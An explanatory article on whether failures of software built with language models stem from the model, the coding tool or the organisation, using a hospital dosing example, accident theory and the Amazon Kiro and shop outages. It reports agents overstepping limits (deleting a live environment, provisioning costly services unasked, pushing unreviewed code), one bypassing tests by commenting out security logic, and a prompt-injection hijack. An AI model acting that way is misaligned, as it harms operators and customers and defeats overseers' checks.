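# Model failure or organisational failure: how to tell why software built with language models goes wrong

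## What lies between a language model and a live critical system, and what can fail at each step?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, which can include working code. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run commands and call other services. Banks, hospitals, shops and governments now depend on software that coding agents have written or changed. Some of it runs critical systems, whose failure can injure people, stop an essential service or cause large losses. When one of these systems breaks after a change that a model wrote, people often disagree about whether to blame the model or the organisation that put the change into service. To follow that disagreement, readers need to know that there are usually several steps between a model's output and a live system, and that different people control them.

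A lot of code now takes this route. On GitHub, where developers store code and work on it together, they submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can inspect before the changes join the main code. In September 2026 more than 40% of pull requests there began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Some technology companies report higher shares for their own code. Google put the figure at 75% of its new code in April, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the figure is 90%, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). These figures do not all measure the same thing, none of them measures the quality of the code, and nobody has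 measured the share across the industry.

### One change, from request to live system

Suppose a hospital uses a program that calculates children's medicine doses from body weight in kilograms. One clinic's scales show pounds, and the hospital wants the program to handle both units. A nurse types in each weight, or a connected scale sends it automatically. This example is invented and simpler than most real changes.

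Someone at the hospital first writes a requirement for the change. If that person does not know about the connected scales, the requirement may cover only typed weights. A programmer or a model could then deliver exactly what the hospital asked for, and the result would still be dangerous. This is a specification fault, a term from dependability engineering, the field that studies how far people can justifiably rely on a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) notes that such faults often come to light only through their consequences.

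Next, a developer turns the requirement into instructions for the coding agent. The product around the model, known as the harness, adds relevant files, standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. It may also compress or drop material to stay within the amount of text the model can take in. The developer and the company that built the harness therefore share control over what the model receives. The developer may forget to mention the scales, or the harness may leave out the file that handles them.

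The model then generates the code. Suppose the code converts pounds to kilograms on the typing screen but does not change the scale connection. If the request and the files covered the scales, this is a model failure, meaning that the output was wrong even though the instructions and information were adequate for the task. If they did not, the problem began earlier. The missing line of code looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart later requires a record of what the model received. The hospital can choose which model to use and for which tasks, but the company that made the model controls its training.

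Next come automated tests, small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected answers. The hospital, or its software supplier, decides which tests exist and whether a failed test blocks the change. Here, a test that types in 44 pounds and expects 20 kilograms will pass, but nobody wrote a test for the scales. Tests may not help if the same model writes both the tests and the code. Avižienis and colleagues observe that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, which whatever detection mechanism is in use cannot tell apart. If a test and the code both rested on the same misreading of the request, the test would pass. An agent with permission to edit files can also change the code to get past a test. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of safety failures that users of coding tools reported on GitHub, mentions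 a case in which failing tests were bypassed by commenting out security logic, that is, turning those lines into notes that the computer ignores.

In code review, another developer reads the proposed change and approves it or sends it back. Review tools normally show the lines that changed. The scale connection did not change, so the reviewer has to think of it unprompted. The organisation decides who reviews and how much time they get. Time is a constraint. In data from 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review times rose when firms adopted AI agents.

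A check's detection rate is the share of existing defects that it finds. Suppose, for illustration, that tests find 60 of every 100 defects and review finds half of the remaining 40. Then 20 defects get through. This calculation needs a review rate measured on the defects that tests missed, which organisations may not have. If review finds 50 of the original 100, but tests would have found all 50 anyway, then 40 get through, the same number as with tests alone. The scale connection is a plausible example of a defect that both checks would miss.

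After review, a named person signs off on the change, which means they put on record that they accept it may proceed. In a small team, this may be the reviewer. In a hospital, it might be someone responsible for patient safety, who has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the risk as well as whether the code looks right. Sign-off fails when the person signing has no evidence, isn't competent to judge it, or signs as a formality.

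The operations team then releases the change. In a staged release, it goes first to one ward or a small share of users, then more widely if no problems appear. This limits how many patients a defect can reach before somebody notices it. The release itself can also go wrong if, for example, the team installs the correct program with a wrong setting, which Avižienis and colleagues class as a configuration fault. A defect that has passed every check and reached the live system is called an escaped defect.

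From here the hospital depends on monitoring (automatic measurements and alarms on the live system) and on people who respond to it. Many monitoring tools watch for crashes and slow responses, but the dosing program returns a wrong dose promptly and without crashing. An alarm on unusually high doses might catch the error, if someone at the hospital had set one.

Rollback returns the system to an earlier version or state. It works only if someone has kept that version and the staff on duty have the authority to restore it. But reinstalling last week's program does not correct the weights the new one has already stored, and it cannot take back a dose that a nurse has given.

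### Faults, errors and failures

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses more or less interchangeably. The distinction is useful in disputes about software. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

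In the hospital, the fault is the missing conversion from pounds to kilograms. It is dormant as long as the connected scales send kilograms. One day a scale sends "44" for a child who weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms, and the program stores 44 kilograms. The fault is now active, and the stored weight is an error. At 10 milligrams of medicine per kilogram, the correct dose is about 200 milligrams. The failure occurs when the program displays 440.

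The error might never have got that far. The child might have gone home without a prescription, a nurse might have typed over the weight, or a maximum-dose check in the program might have rejected the result. Avižienis and colleagues call a safeguard like the maximum-dose check protective redundancy, because its purpose is to keep an error from becoming a failure. They also note that systems usually contain some unplanned redundancy, which can have the same effect. A system may therefore have run without incident because of good safeguards or luck, and its record alone does not show which.

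The chain repeats from one system to the next, because the failure of one component is a fault in the system that contains it. The model's wrong output is a failure of the model and a fault in the hospital's software, where tests, review and other safeguards may stop it from going further. If they don't, and the wrong dose appears on the screen, the software has failed, and the ward now has a fault that a pharmacist may still catch. Someone who says the model failed and someone who says the hospital failed can both be right, since they may be talking about different links in the chain.

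Two details of the definitions matter for questions of blame. Faults include omissions, so a missing test can count as a fault, as can a wrong line of code. And because a fault is an *adjudged* cause, naming one takes judgement as well as observation. How to make that judgement is a question for theories of causation. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults that remain in large, complex software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of conditions and can be very hard to reproduce, so an investigator may be sure that a failure happened but unable to make it happen again.

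### The model, the harness and the organisation

News reports tend to say that "the AI" did something. The phrase can cover three things that different parties control.

| Part | Who controls it | A fault that could begin there |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The company that trained it | The model receives a clear request and the right files, and still leaves out the conversion |
| The harness | The company that builds the coding tool, which may or may not also make the model | The tool drops a needed file, or runs a command that its own permission rules should have blocked |
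| The organisation's configuration of both | The organisation using the tool, or its contractor | An administrator turns off permission prompts, or gives the agent a password for the live database |

A harness failure is a malfunction of the product around the model. An organisational failure occurs when the people or organisation deploying the tool lack, skip or weaken a safeguard they could reasonably have had. This includes missing tests and hurried reviews as well as poor configuration, such as loose permission settings.

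The harness gets the least attention of the three, although it is a large piece of software. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) divides a typical coding tool into six components, which handle the user interface, the assembly of prompts and context, communication with the model and planning, calls to tools, the running of commands, and the memory of what has happened so far. Even the component that communicates with the model contains a lot of ordinary code, such as code that interprets the model's replies and retries failed calls.

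All this code has bugs, and Zhang and colleagues examined 3,864 of them in Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They traced 37.3% to errors in configuration, integration, or the interfaces through which programs call one another. The study shows that harness faults are common, but it was not designed to compare them with the other two kinds, so the figure should not be read as the harness's share of all failures. The researchers excluded reports that came from users' own misuse or configuration errors, and they generally did not treat a model's one-off inaccuracies as bugs.

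It can also be hard to tell from outside whether the model or the harness failed. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GitHub launched Copilot Fusion, which selects the model, or mix of models, for each step of a coding task. If such a product sends a difficult step to a model that is too weak for it, the output will look like a model failure, even though the harness chose the model. An investigator could see this only from a provenance record showing which tool, model, instructions and people produced and approved the change.

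### Generated code and agents acting on live systems

In the dosing example, the model only produced code, and people at the hospital had several chances to stop it before they released it and it could affect a patient. An agent can also act on a live system directly. Suppose the hospital gives an agent access to the live database and asks it to remove duplicate patient records. If the agent runs a command that deletes the wrong records, the deletion takes effect immediately, without the review by a colleague or the trial on a ward that can catch faulty code before release.

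Al Hasan and Biswas call this a shift from suggestion to execution and consider it the main source of the risks they study. In one of their cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. Without any warning, the agent created an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost roughly $30.

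The 2004 taxonomy predates coding agents, but its categories can cover both a model that writes code for later release and an agent that works on a live system. The model fits the category of development tools, and its mistakes become development faults inside the finished system. The agent is closer to an administrator, which Avižienis and colleagues define as an entity, human or otherwise, with authority to manage, modify, repair and use the system. An administrator's mistakes reach the system from outside. Avižienis and colleagues say such external faults usually do harm only where the system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one in. For an agent, the obvious candidate is a permission wider than the task required.

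The useful safeguards are therefore deployment controls, the technical or procedural limits on what reaches a live system. An organisation can limit the agent to reading data, have it work on a copy, or require a person to approve each destructive command. This approval is also a form of review, though the person sees one command at a time and may know little about what it will affect. Backups matter more than for faulty code, because reinstalling an earlier version of the program will not restore deleted records.

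Many real arrangements fall between the two. A coding agent on a developer's laptop may hold credentials for the live database because the developer does. An agent may also have permission to merge its own code and start a release, so its code can go live as quickly as a direct command. Al Hasan and Biswas cite a user who complained that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had pushed code to the shared repository without the user's verification. The production system crashed and needed an emergency rollback. A written policy requiring human review of every change will not stop an agent that has permission to release without it, so an organisation that relies on review also has to withhold that permission.

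## What does it mean to say that the model, or the organisation, caused a failure?

Suppose the hospital's dosing program has gone live without the conversion, and it shows 440 milligrams for a child who needs 200. The hospital blames the model for leaving out a line of code, and the company that sells the coding tool blames the hospital for never testing the connected scales. The two sides might accept every fact in the record and still disagree because they are answering different questions.

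People use the word "cause" when answering three different questions. The first is which earlier events and omissions the wrong dose depended on. The second is who is answerable for the dose, meaning who has to account for it and bear the consequences. The third is what the hospital, the vendor or anyone else would do best to change. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* draws a similar distinction between using the word to predict what will happen under given conditions, to explain something that has happened, and to decide how far someone is responsible for it.

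The answers can point to different parties. An employer may have to pay for harm that only an employee caused. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes the programmer Armin Ronacher on code that AI writes for him: "I still treat every line as my responsibility." He accepts that he must answer for the code, but he isn't saying that every mistake in it began with him. Someone else may be best placed to prevent the failure. The maker of the scales may have done nothing wrong by sending numbers without units, but if it sent the units too, the dosing program could reject weights in pounds. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes preventing future incidents as the main goal of incident analysis. A report written with that goal may focus on whatever is easiest to change, and readers looking for a culprit can mistake that focus for a finding of blame.

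### The but-for test

The usual test for dependence is to imagine the same situation with one thing removed. In law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is whether the victim would have been harmed as she was but for the defendant's action. If the harm would have happened anyway, the action normally does not count as a cause.

In the hospital case, the model's omission was a cause, because the program would have shown 200 milligrams if the model had written the conversion for the scales. The hospital's failure to install a maximum-dose check was also a cause, because a check that rejected 440 milligrams would have stopped the program from showing that dose. The encyclopedia describes factors like these as "individually necessary and only jointly sufficient" and treats them as the ordinary case. Neither the vendor nor the hospital can therefore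 clear its own side by proving that the other's omission was a cause.

The test also picks out many conditions that nobody would want to blame. For example, the wrong dose would not have happened if nobody had bought the scales. The test does not rank the conditions it picks out, so singling one out requires a further standard. Under the definitions of model failure and organisational failure, that standard is whether the model had adequate information and whether the organisation could reasonably have had the safeguard.

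Some serious lapses fail the but-for test. Suppose the hospital's reviewer approved the change without reading it, but a careful reader would also have missed the scale connection. Then skipping the review made no difference to this child. The hospital is still answerable for breaking its own rule and still has good reason to fix its reviews. Investigators can establish what a careful reader would have noticed by using the substitution test, in which they consider whether the outcome would have differed with another competent person or tool in the same position.

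The but-for test gives strange results when either of two omissions would have been enough to cause the failure. Imagine that an alarm on high doses would have protected the child only if one team had switched it on and another had put someone on duty to answer it. Neither team did. Each can truthfully say that doing its part would have changed nothing, because the other team had not done its own. Each omission therefore fails the test, although the child would have been protected if both teams had acted.

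Philosophers call such cases overdetermination, and a standard example is two hunters who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. One response is the NESS test, under which a factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Both teams' omissions pass, because the missing conversion combined with either the silent alarm or the empty roster was enough for the dose to go unchallenged. Critics object, according to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that the test relies on generalisations that are rarely reliable outside inorganic physical processes, and that human decisions do not follow settled patterns. In a software dispute, an investigator can add the conversion, run the program again and see 200 on the screen, but it is much harder to establish whether a tired nurse would have acted on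 an alarm.

### Why "root cause" depends on where the search stops

The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calls it "fundamentally wrong" to attribute a failure to a single root cause, as incident reports often do. He argues that hospitals, power grids and similar systems have many layers of defence, so a catastrophe happens only when several small failures combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. In his view, naming one root cause reflects a social need to blame something specific. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a blog post on software outages, adopts his argument. It suggests that engineers keep looking for a single cause because some are uncomfortable discussing mistakes and want the investigation to end, because some failures are too complex to keep in one's head, and because hindsight makes the cause seem simple.

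The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that an investigator working backwards from an accident can always add an earlier event, so the root cause depends on the rule for when to stop. If the purpose is to assign blame, the search often stops at someone suitable to blame. Leveson's example is an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot entered "R" in the flight computer, which stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how these events were linked, all consistent with the undisputed facts. They include the pilot's failure to verify the new course, the airline's training, a mismatch between the printed chart and the computer, and the lack of a worldwide standard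 for navigation databases.

Researchers who classify AI failures need stopping rules too, and the choice of rule affects their results. The instructions for sorting failed coding sessions in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) include "Prefer the concrete defect over failure to detect the defect." Under that rule, the hospital case would count as a missing conversion, and the missing test would normally not be counted. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of outages in services that run AI models, assigned incidents with several contributing factors to whichever factor appeared earliest in the incident summary, so its results depend partly on how someone wrote each summary. Such rules help researchers classify cases consistently, but readers can learn little from a claim that some percentage of failures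 "came from" the model or from poor testing unless they know which rule was used.

Cook shows that no single contributor is enough to cause a failure, but some contributors can still be larger or less excusable than others. His argument also assumes a system with many defences. A small company that gives an agent the password to its only database, with no backup, has few defences, so one wrong command may be almost enough to cause a failure.

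### Active failures and latent conditions

Much of the vocabulary for errors that get past several defences comes from *Human error*, by the psychologist James Reason (2000). An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or system, such as a slip, a mistake or a broken rule. Its effects on the defences are usually short-lived. A latent condition is a weakness that exists before the incident and lets an error do harm. It arises from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and those decisions may have been sensible at the time. Latent conditions can make errors more likely, for example through time pressure or understaffing, and can leave long-lasting gaps in the defences, such as alarms that nobody trusts.

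Reason compares the defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when holes in many slices briefly line up. He thinks nearly all adverse events combine active failures and latent conditions, but he recommends concentrating on latent conditions because an organisation can find and correct them before anything happens, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee. He also sees latent conditions as the source of active failures, so dealing with those failures one at a time does not prevent new ones.

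Reason wrote about people, and his distinction between active failures and latent conditions does not map neatly onto model errors and organisational weaknesses. An agent that deletes live patient records resembles a person committing an active failure, because the act affects the system directly. But a missing line in generated code is more like a latent condition, since it can lie dormant for months.

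Both vendors and customers can create latent conditions. James Reason traces them partly to the decisions of designers and builders, so a vendor that ships an agent with weak default permissions has created one, and a hospital that leaves those defaults in place has added another.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adapts this kind of thinking to agents. It separates an agent's "cognitive errors", which are closest to the incident, from the system factors and contextual factors that lead to them. System factors are choices in design and development, while contextual factors include the tools and web pages available to the agent. In one example, malicious text on a web page hijacks an agent's goals. The paper treats better filtering of the agent's input and blocking its access to such pages as complementary remedies, and acknowledges that the line between system and context can blur.

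### Accidents in which every part works

An accident can also happen when no component has failed, in which case more reliable components would not have prevented it. Leveson describes a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it did exactly that. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the atmosphere.

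Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when a system's controls, which include management and regulation as well as machinery, do not enforce its safety constraints. For the dosing program, one constraint might be that it never calculates a dose from a weight whose unit it does not know. If the hospital's written requirement covered only typed weights, everyone could do their own task correctly and still no one would be responsible for enforcing that constraint. Leveson's method would lead an investigator to ask who should have been responsible and what they would have needed to enforce it.

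A controller, whether human or automated, acts on beliefs about the current state of the system, and those beliefs can go out of date. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, analyses the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor, could not react with the catalyst. Tests had originally supported this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. When the two did react, a protective device shut as designed to keep liquid out of the flare, and this trapped the gas. A software team can make the same kind of mistake if an agent has rewritten much of a program since the reviewers last understood it.

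In Leveson's view, safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers can measure how reliable a valve is, but it makes no sense to call the valve safe without knowing what plant it is in. Similarly, a model's score on a coding benchmark is evidence of its reliability on those tasks, but cannot establish that the model is safe to use on a hospital's dosing program.

The control view is less helpful in some disputes. Leveson argues that software does not "fail" as a valve does and usually contributes to losses by doing what its developers intended. That fits the badly written requirement better than it fits a model that leaves out part of an adequate requirement, since nobody intended the omission. Her method also looks for every inadequate control rather than deciding which party was most at fault, which she considers an advantage because blame tends to end an inquiry early. But a hospital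 deciding whether to keep its coding tool needs findings about the tool itself.

### When "the system failed" excuses a bad tool

Critics of system explanations worry that a defective tool could always escape scrutiny. Every defect that reaches a live system either got past a check or was never checked for, and afterwards somebody can nearly always describe a safeguard that would have caught it. The customer is then a but-for cause every time, and the vendor can always say that the customer's process failed. Cook himself partly answers this worry by cautioning that knowing the outcome makes the warning signs seem more obvious than they were. The word "reasonably" in the definition of organisational failure is meant to exclude safeguards that only hindsight would suggest.

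*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared vendors' policy documents for nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently make users responsible for the correctness of the output, however much the agent did on its own. Treude considers this coherent for a closely supervised assistant but less clearly adequate for agents that plan and carry out larger changes. These terms allocate responsibility between vendor and customer, which is separate from how the law would treat an injured patient's claim. They are not evidence of what caused a particular failure.

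The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, shows how people can miss a defect in the product if they look only at the user's side. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts six known accidents in which patients received massive overdoses. When a technician rapidly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. Better clinic procedures might have limited the harm, but the software was defective and the technicians had almost no way of knowing. Elish also cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who used the case to illustrate "the problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to see which of them were responsible. Attributing a failure to a system can therefore hide people inside the vendor as well.

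This is a fair objection to how people use system explanations, but Reason and Leveson both include the toolmaker in theirs. Reason counts designers' decisions among the latent conditions, and Leveson's seven explanations of the Cali crash include deficiencies in the flight computer and in the information its database supplier gave the airlines. Saying "the system failed" excuses the tool only if the speaker counts the customer, but not the vendor, as part of the system.

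### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over what happened. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspaper headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had also ignored recurring problems with the filters whose blockage started the accident. Elish accepts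 that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to judging their actions in isolation from those of the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

In software, the developer who approved a change is an obvious candidate for this role. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents with providers' terms of service. The documentation for one of them, Cursor, describes a product that can assess the risk of a change and approve it if the risk is below a threshold that a person set earlier, but Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. Farrag and Saber consider such a separation between who acts and who bears the consequences consistent with the risk Elish describes. They add that a person's control over the agent depends on how the tool is configured, not on that person's attention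 or skill. They studied documents rather than incidents, and the user in these contracts is usually an organisation, so they cannot show which individuals end up taking the blame.

It is sometimes fair to hold a reviewer answerable. Ronacher says that he reviews every line and shapes the architecture of his software, which gives him control over the result. A hospital developer who must approve forty changes in a shift, on a screen that never shows the scale connection, has much less control. Her approval may pass the but-for test if a refusal would have stopped the change. How far she should answer for it depends on whether she had the information, time and authority to refuse.

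### Counting escaped defects

For a single wrong dose, the but-for test can establish that the model's error and the missing safeguard were both causes, but it cannot measure how much each contributed. Over many changes, arithmetic can show what difference each one makes. If each change carries at most one serious defect, the expected number that escape is

escaped defects = *N* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*)

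where *N* is the number of changes, *d* is the share that carry a serious defect, *r* is the detection rate of review, and *c* is the detection rate of the release checks that follow it. In the invented figures below, the release checks always catch half of what reaches them.

| | Starting point | More changes, weaker review | Worse model only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
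| Share with a serious defect | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Serious defects | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Review detection rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Caught in review | 16 | 24 | 64 |
| Caught by release checks | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Escaped | 2 | 8 | 8 |

At the starting point, reviewers catch 80% of defects and 2 escape. Suppose the organisation then uses its coding agent to double the number of changes, and its reviewers, who now have less time for each change, catch only 60% of the defects. Now 8 defects escape, although the model is as good as before. If only the volume had doubled, or only review had weakened, 4 would have escaped. Because the two changes multiply each other's effect, dividing the increase between them requires an additional rule.

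The last column shows the converse case. The organisation handles the same number of changes with the same checks, but the model's defect rate rises from 2% to 8%, and again 8 defects escape. The two cases look the same in the live system and at the release checks, which catch 8 defects in both. They differ at review, which finds 24 defects among 2,000 changes in the first case and 64 among 1,000 in the second. An organisation that doesn't count the defects its reviewers find would struggle to tell a worse model from a weaker process.

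The formula also shows why the best remedy may be to change something other than what was at fault. In the middle column, the number of escaped defects falls from 8 to 4 if review returns to 80%, if a better model halves the defect rate, or if the release checks catch 75% instead of 50%. The organisation might reasonably choose the cheapest of these, even if it blames its own review policy for the increase.

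A detection rate depends on the defects as well as on the people looking for them. Suppose a new model puts serious defects in only 1.5% of 1,000 changes, but the defects are subtler, and equally careful reviewers catch 60% of them instead of 80%. Of the 15 defects, 6 get past review and 3 reach the live system, one more than at the starting point. The number rises even though the model makes fewer errors and nobody at the organisation has become less careful.

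All these results assume that the checks are independent, so that a defect that gets past review is as likely as any other to get past the release checks. Without that assumption, the same detection rates can produce very different outcomes. At the starting point, review misses 4 of the 20 defects and the release checks can find 10 of the 20. If those 10 include all 4 that review missed, no defects escape, but if review has already caught all 10, 4 escape, which is twice the number in the table. In the middle column, anywhere from 0 to 16 defects could escape.

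It is often wrong to assume that safeguards fail independently, because pressure on an organisation can weaken several at once. Leveson cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that major accidents often result from a gradual drift towards the limits of safe practice under pressure to cut costs, and not from independent failures that happen to coincide. Pressure to produce more, which doubles the number of changes and hurries the reviewers, may also lead someone to shorten the release checks. In the middle column, if those checks caught 25% of the defects that reached them instead of 50%, 12 defects would escape instead of 8, again with no change in the model.

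## What happened in the incidents where the cause was disputed?

The hospital's wrong dose was easy to analyse because the example included all the facts. After a real failure, the company that deployed the tool usually holds the logs, the vendor has a product to defend, and the employees who talk to reporters often do so anonymously. In several well-known incidents from 2025 and 2026, the parties agree on many of the events, but their disagreements often depend on details that only one of them could supply.

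### Amazon's cost tool, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer stopped working in part of mainland China. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, use this service to see what they are spending. Amazon accepts that the interruption happened and that the engineer involved was using Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells.

Most of the other details come from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers had acted without the second person's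 approval they would normally obtain. All these sources were anonymous. Amazon wrote an internal postmortem, a review of what went wrong, but according to The Stack (2026), only about one AWS postmortem a year becomes fully public.

Amazon told the newspaper that this was "user error, not AI error". In a public statement the next day, it blamed a "misconfigured role". A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on in the cloud, and this one allowed more than the engineer expected. Amazon said that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

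It is less clear whether Amazon accepts that Kiro deleted the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* (2026) notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. *What really caused that AWS outage in December* (2026), an opinion column, reports that AWS did confirm it, but the AWS comments it quotes are all about permissions. *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, still says the deletion "reportedly" happened. Kiro probably did delete the environment. Four people described the deletion, and Amazon did not contradict them in its statement, although it called another of the newspaper's claims "entirely false".

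That other claim concerned an earlier outage, which three employees linked to another Amazon assistant, Amazon Q Developer. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire (2026) that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS, although Amazon's earlier denial sounds as if it never took place. So the dispute was about where in Amazon the outage happened.

### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon is right about the permission. If the role had been narrower, AWS would have refused the deletion, whether the request came from Kiro, a script or a person. The role therefore passes the but-for test. Software without a language model can cause outages too. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) mentions a far more serious AWS outage in October 2025, which Amazon blamed on a bug in its automation software.

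But the argument shows only that the permission was necessary for the outage, not that the agent's choice was sound. A broad role permits many actions, and on the reported facts the outage depended on Kiro taking this one. If Kiro had made a smaller repair with the same role, Cost Explorer would presumably have kept running, so the agent's choice also passes the but-for test.

Amazon's answer also doesn't address whether a competent engineer would have deleted the environment, which is what the substitution test depends on. It shows only that any tool with that role could have done so. Many engineers have permissions that would let them destroy a live system, but they don't use them that way.

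Whether this was a model failure depends on what Kiro's instructions and files indicated about the environment. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a disposable test environment. If there was good reason to think this one was disposable, a careful engineer might have done the same, and the fault lies with the information Kiro was given. If the instructions and files showed a live service that customers were using, the choice looks like a model failure. Nobody outside Amazon can tell which, because Amazon has not released the instructions.

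Amazon's explanation has a second gap. Amazon says that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default. This prompt is part of the harness, whereas the role belongs to the AWS account, so an over-broad role explains why AWS carried out the deletion but not why the prompt failed to stop it. Someone may have turned the prompts off, which would be an organisational failure. The engineer may have approved a request that plainly described the deletion, or one too vague to show what would happen. Or the prompt may have been on but never appeared, which would be a harness failure.

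According to *What really caused that AWS outage in December*, AWS would not say what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had answered, but a spokesperson told the columnist that the engineer was "confused by what privileges that they had". An engineer who believed the role could not delete anything important might approve requests without much thought. The columnist guesses that Kiro asked something vague about cleaning up the environment. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". This fits the theory that the approval prompts were turned off, but the employee was anonymous and the remark covered both outages.

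The phrase "user error" also suggests one careless person and obscures who else contributed. By Amazon's own account, the engineer had permissions they did not know about. Whoever set up that role also contributed to the mistake, as did whoever allowed changes to a live system without a second approval. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production. Under the definitions used here, Amazon has described an organisational failure, and its new peer review rule addresses one. The model may also have failed in the same incident.

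Both sides had reasons to favour their own account. Amazon sells Kiro to customers who would not want to hear that it had deleted a live environment. The Financial Times reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that some employees doubted the tools were useful for most of their work. Its sources may therefore have welcomed a story about the tools' risks. Amazon also told the newspaper that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. Figures for mistakes per change, with and without the tools, would make that claim much stronger, but they would not show what went wrong in December.

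### Amazon's shop, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not check out, see prices or open their account details, and more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026). Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". This explanation identifies the step at which the failure occurred, but not how the code was produced or checked.

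A few days later, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026) described a briefing note for a meeting of the shop's engineers. The note referred to a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems or customers. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics. Its list of contributing factors included new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The newspaper saw the note, so this is better evidence than an employee's recollection. But the note was written before the meeting and did not identify the incidents, so it records what managers suspected at the time rather than the result of an investigation.

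Somebody then reportedly removed the reference to AI before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this report to the Financial Times, which had viewed both versions. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) attributes it to CNBC and says that both newsrooms had seen internal documents. A manager might remove the phrase because it was wrong or merely because it was embarrassing, so the deletion doesn't show whether the first version was accurate.

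Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon described the meeting as a routine weekly review and denied introducing the new approval rules that the Financial Times had reported.

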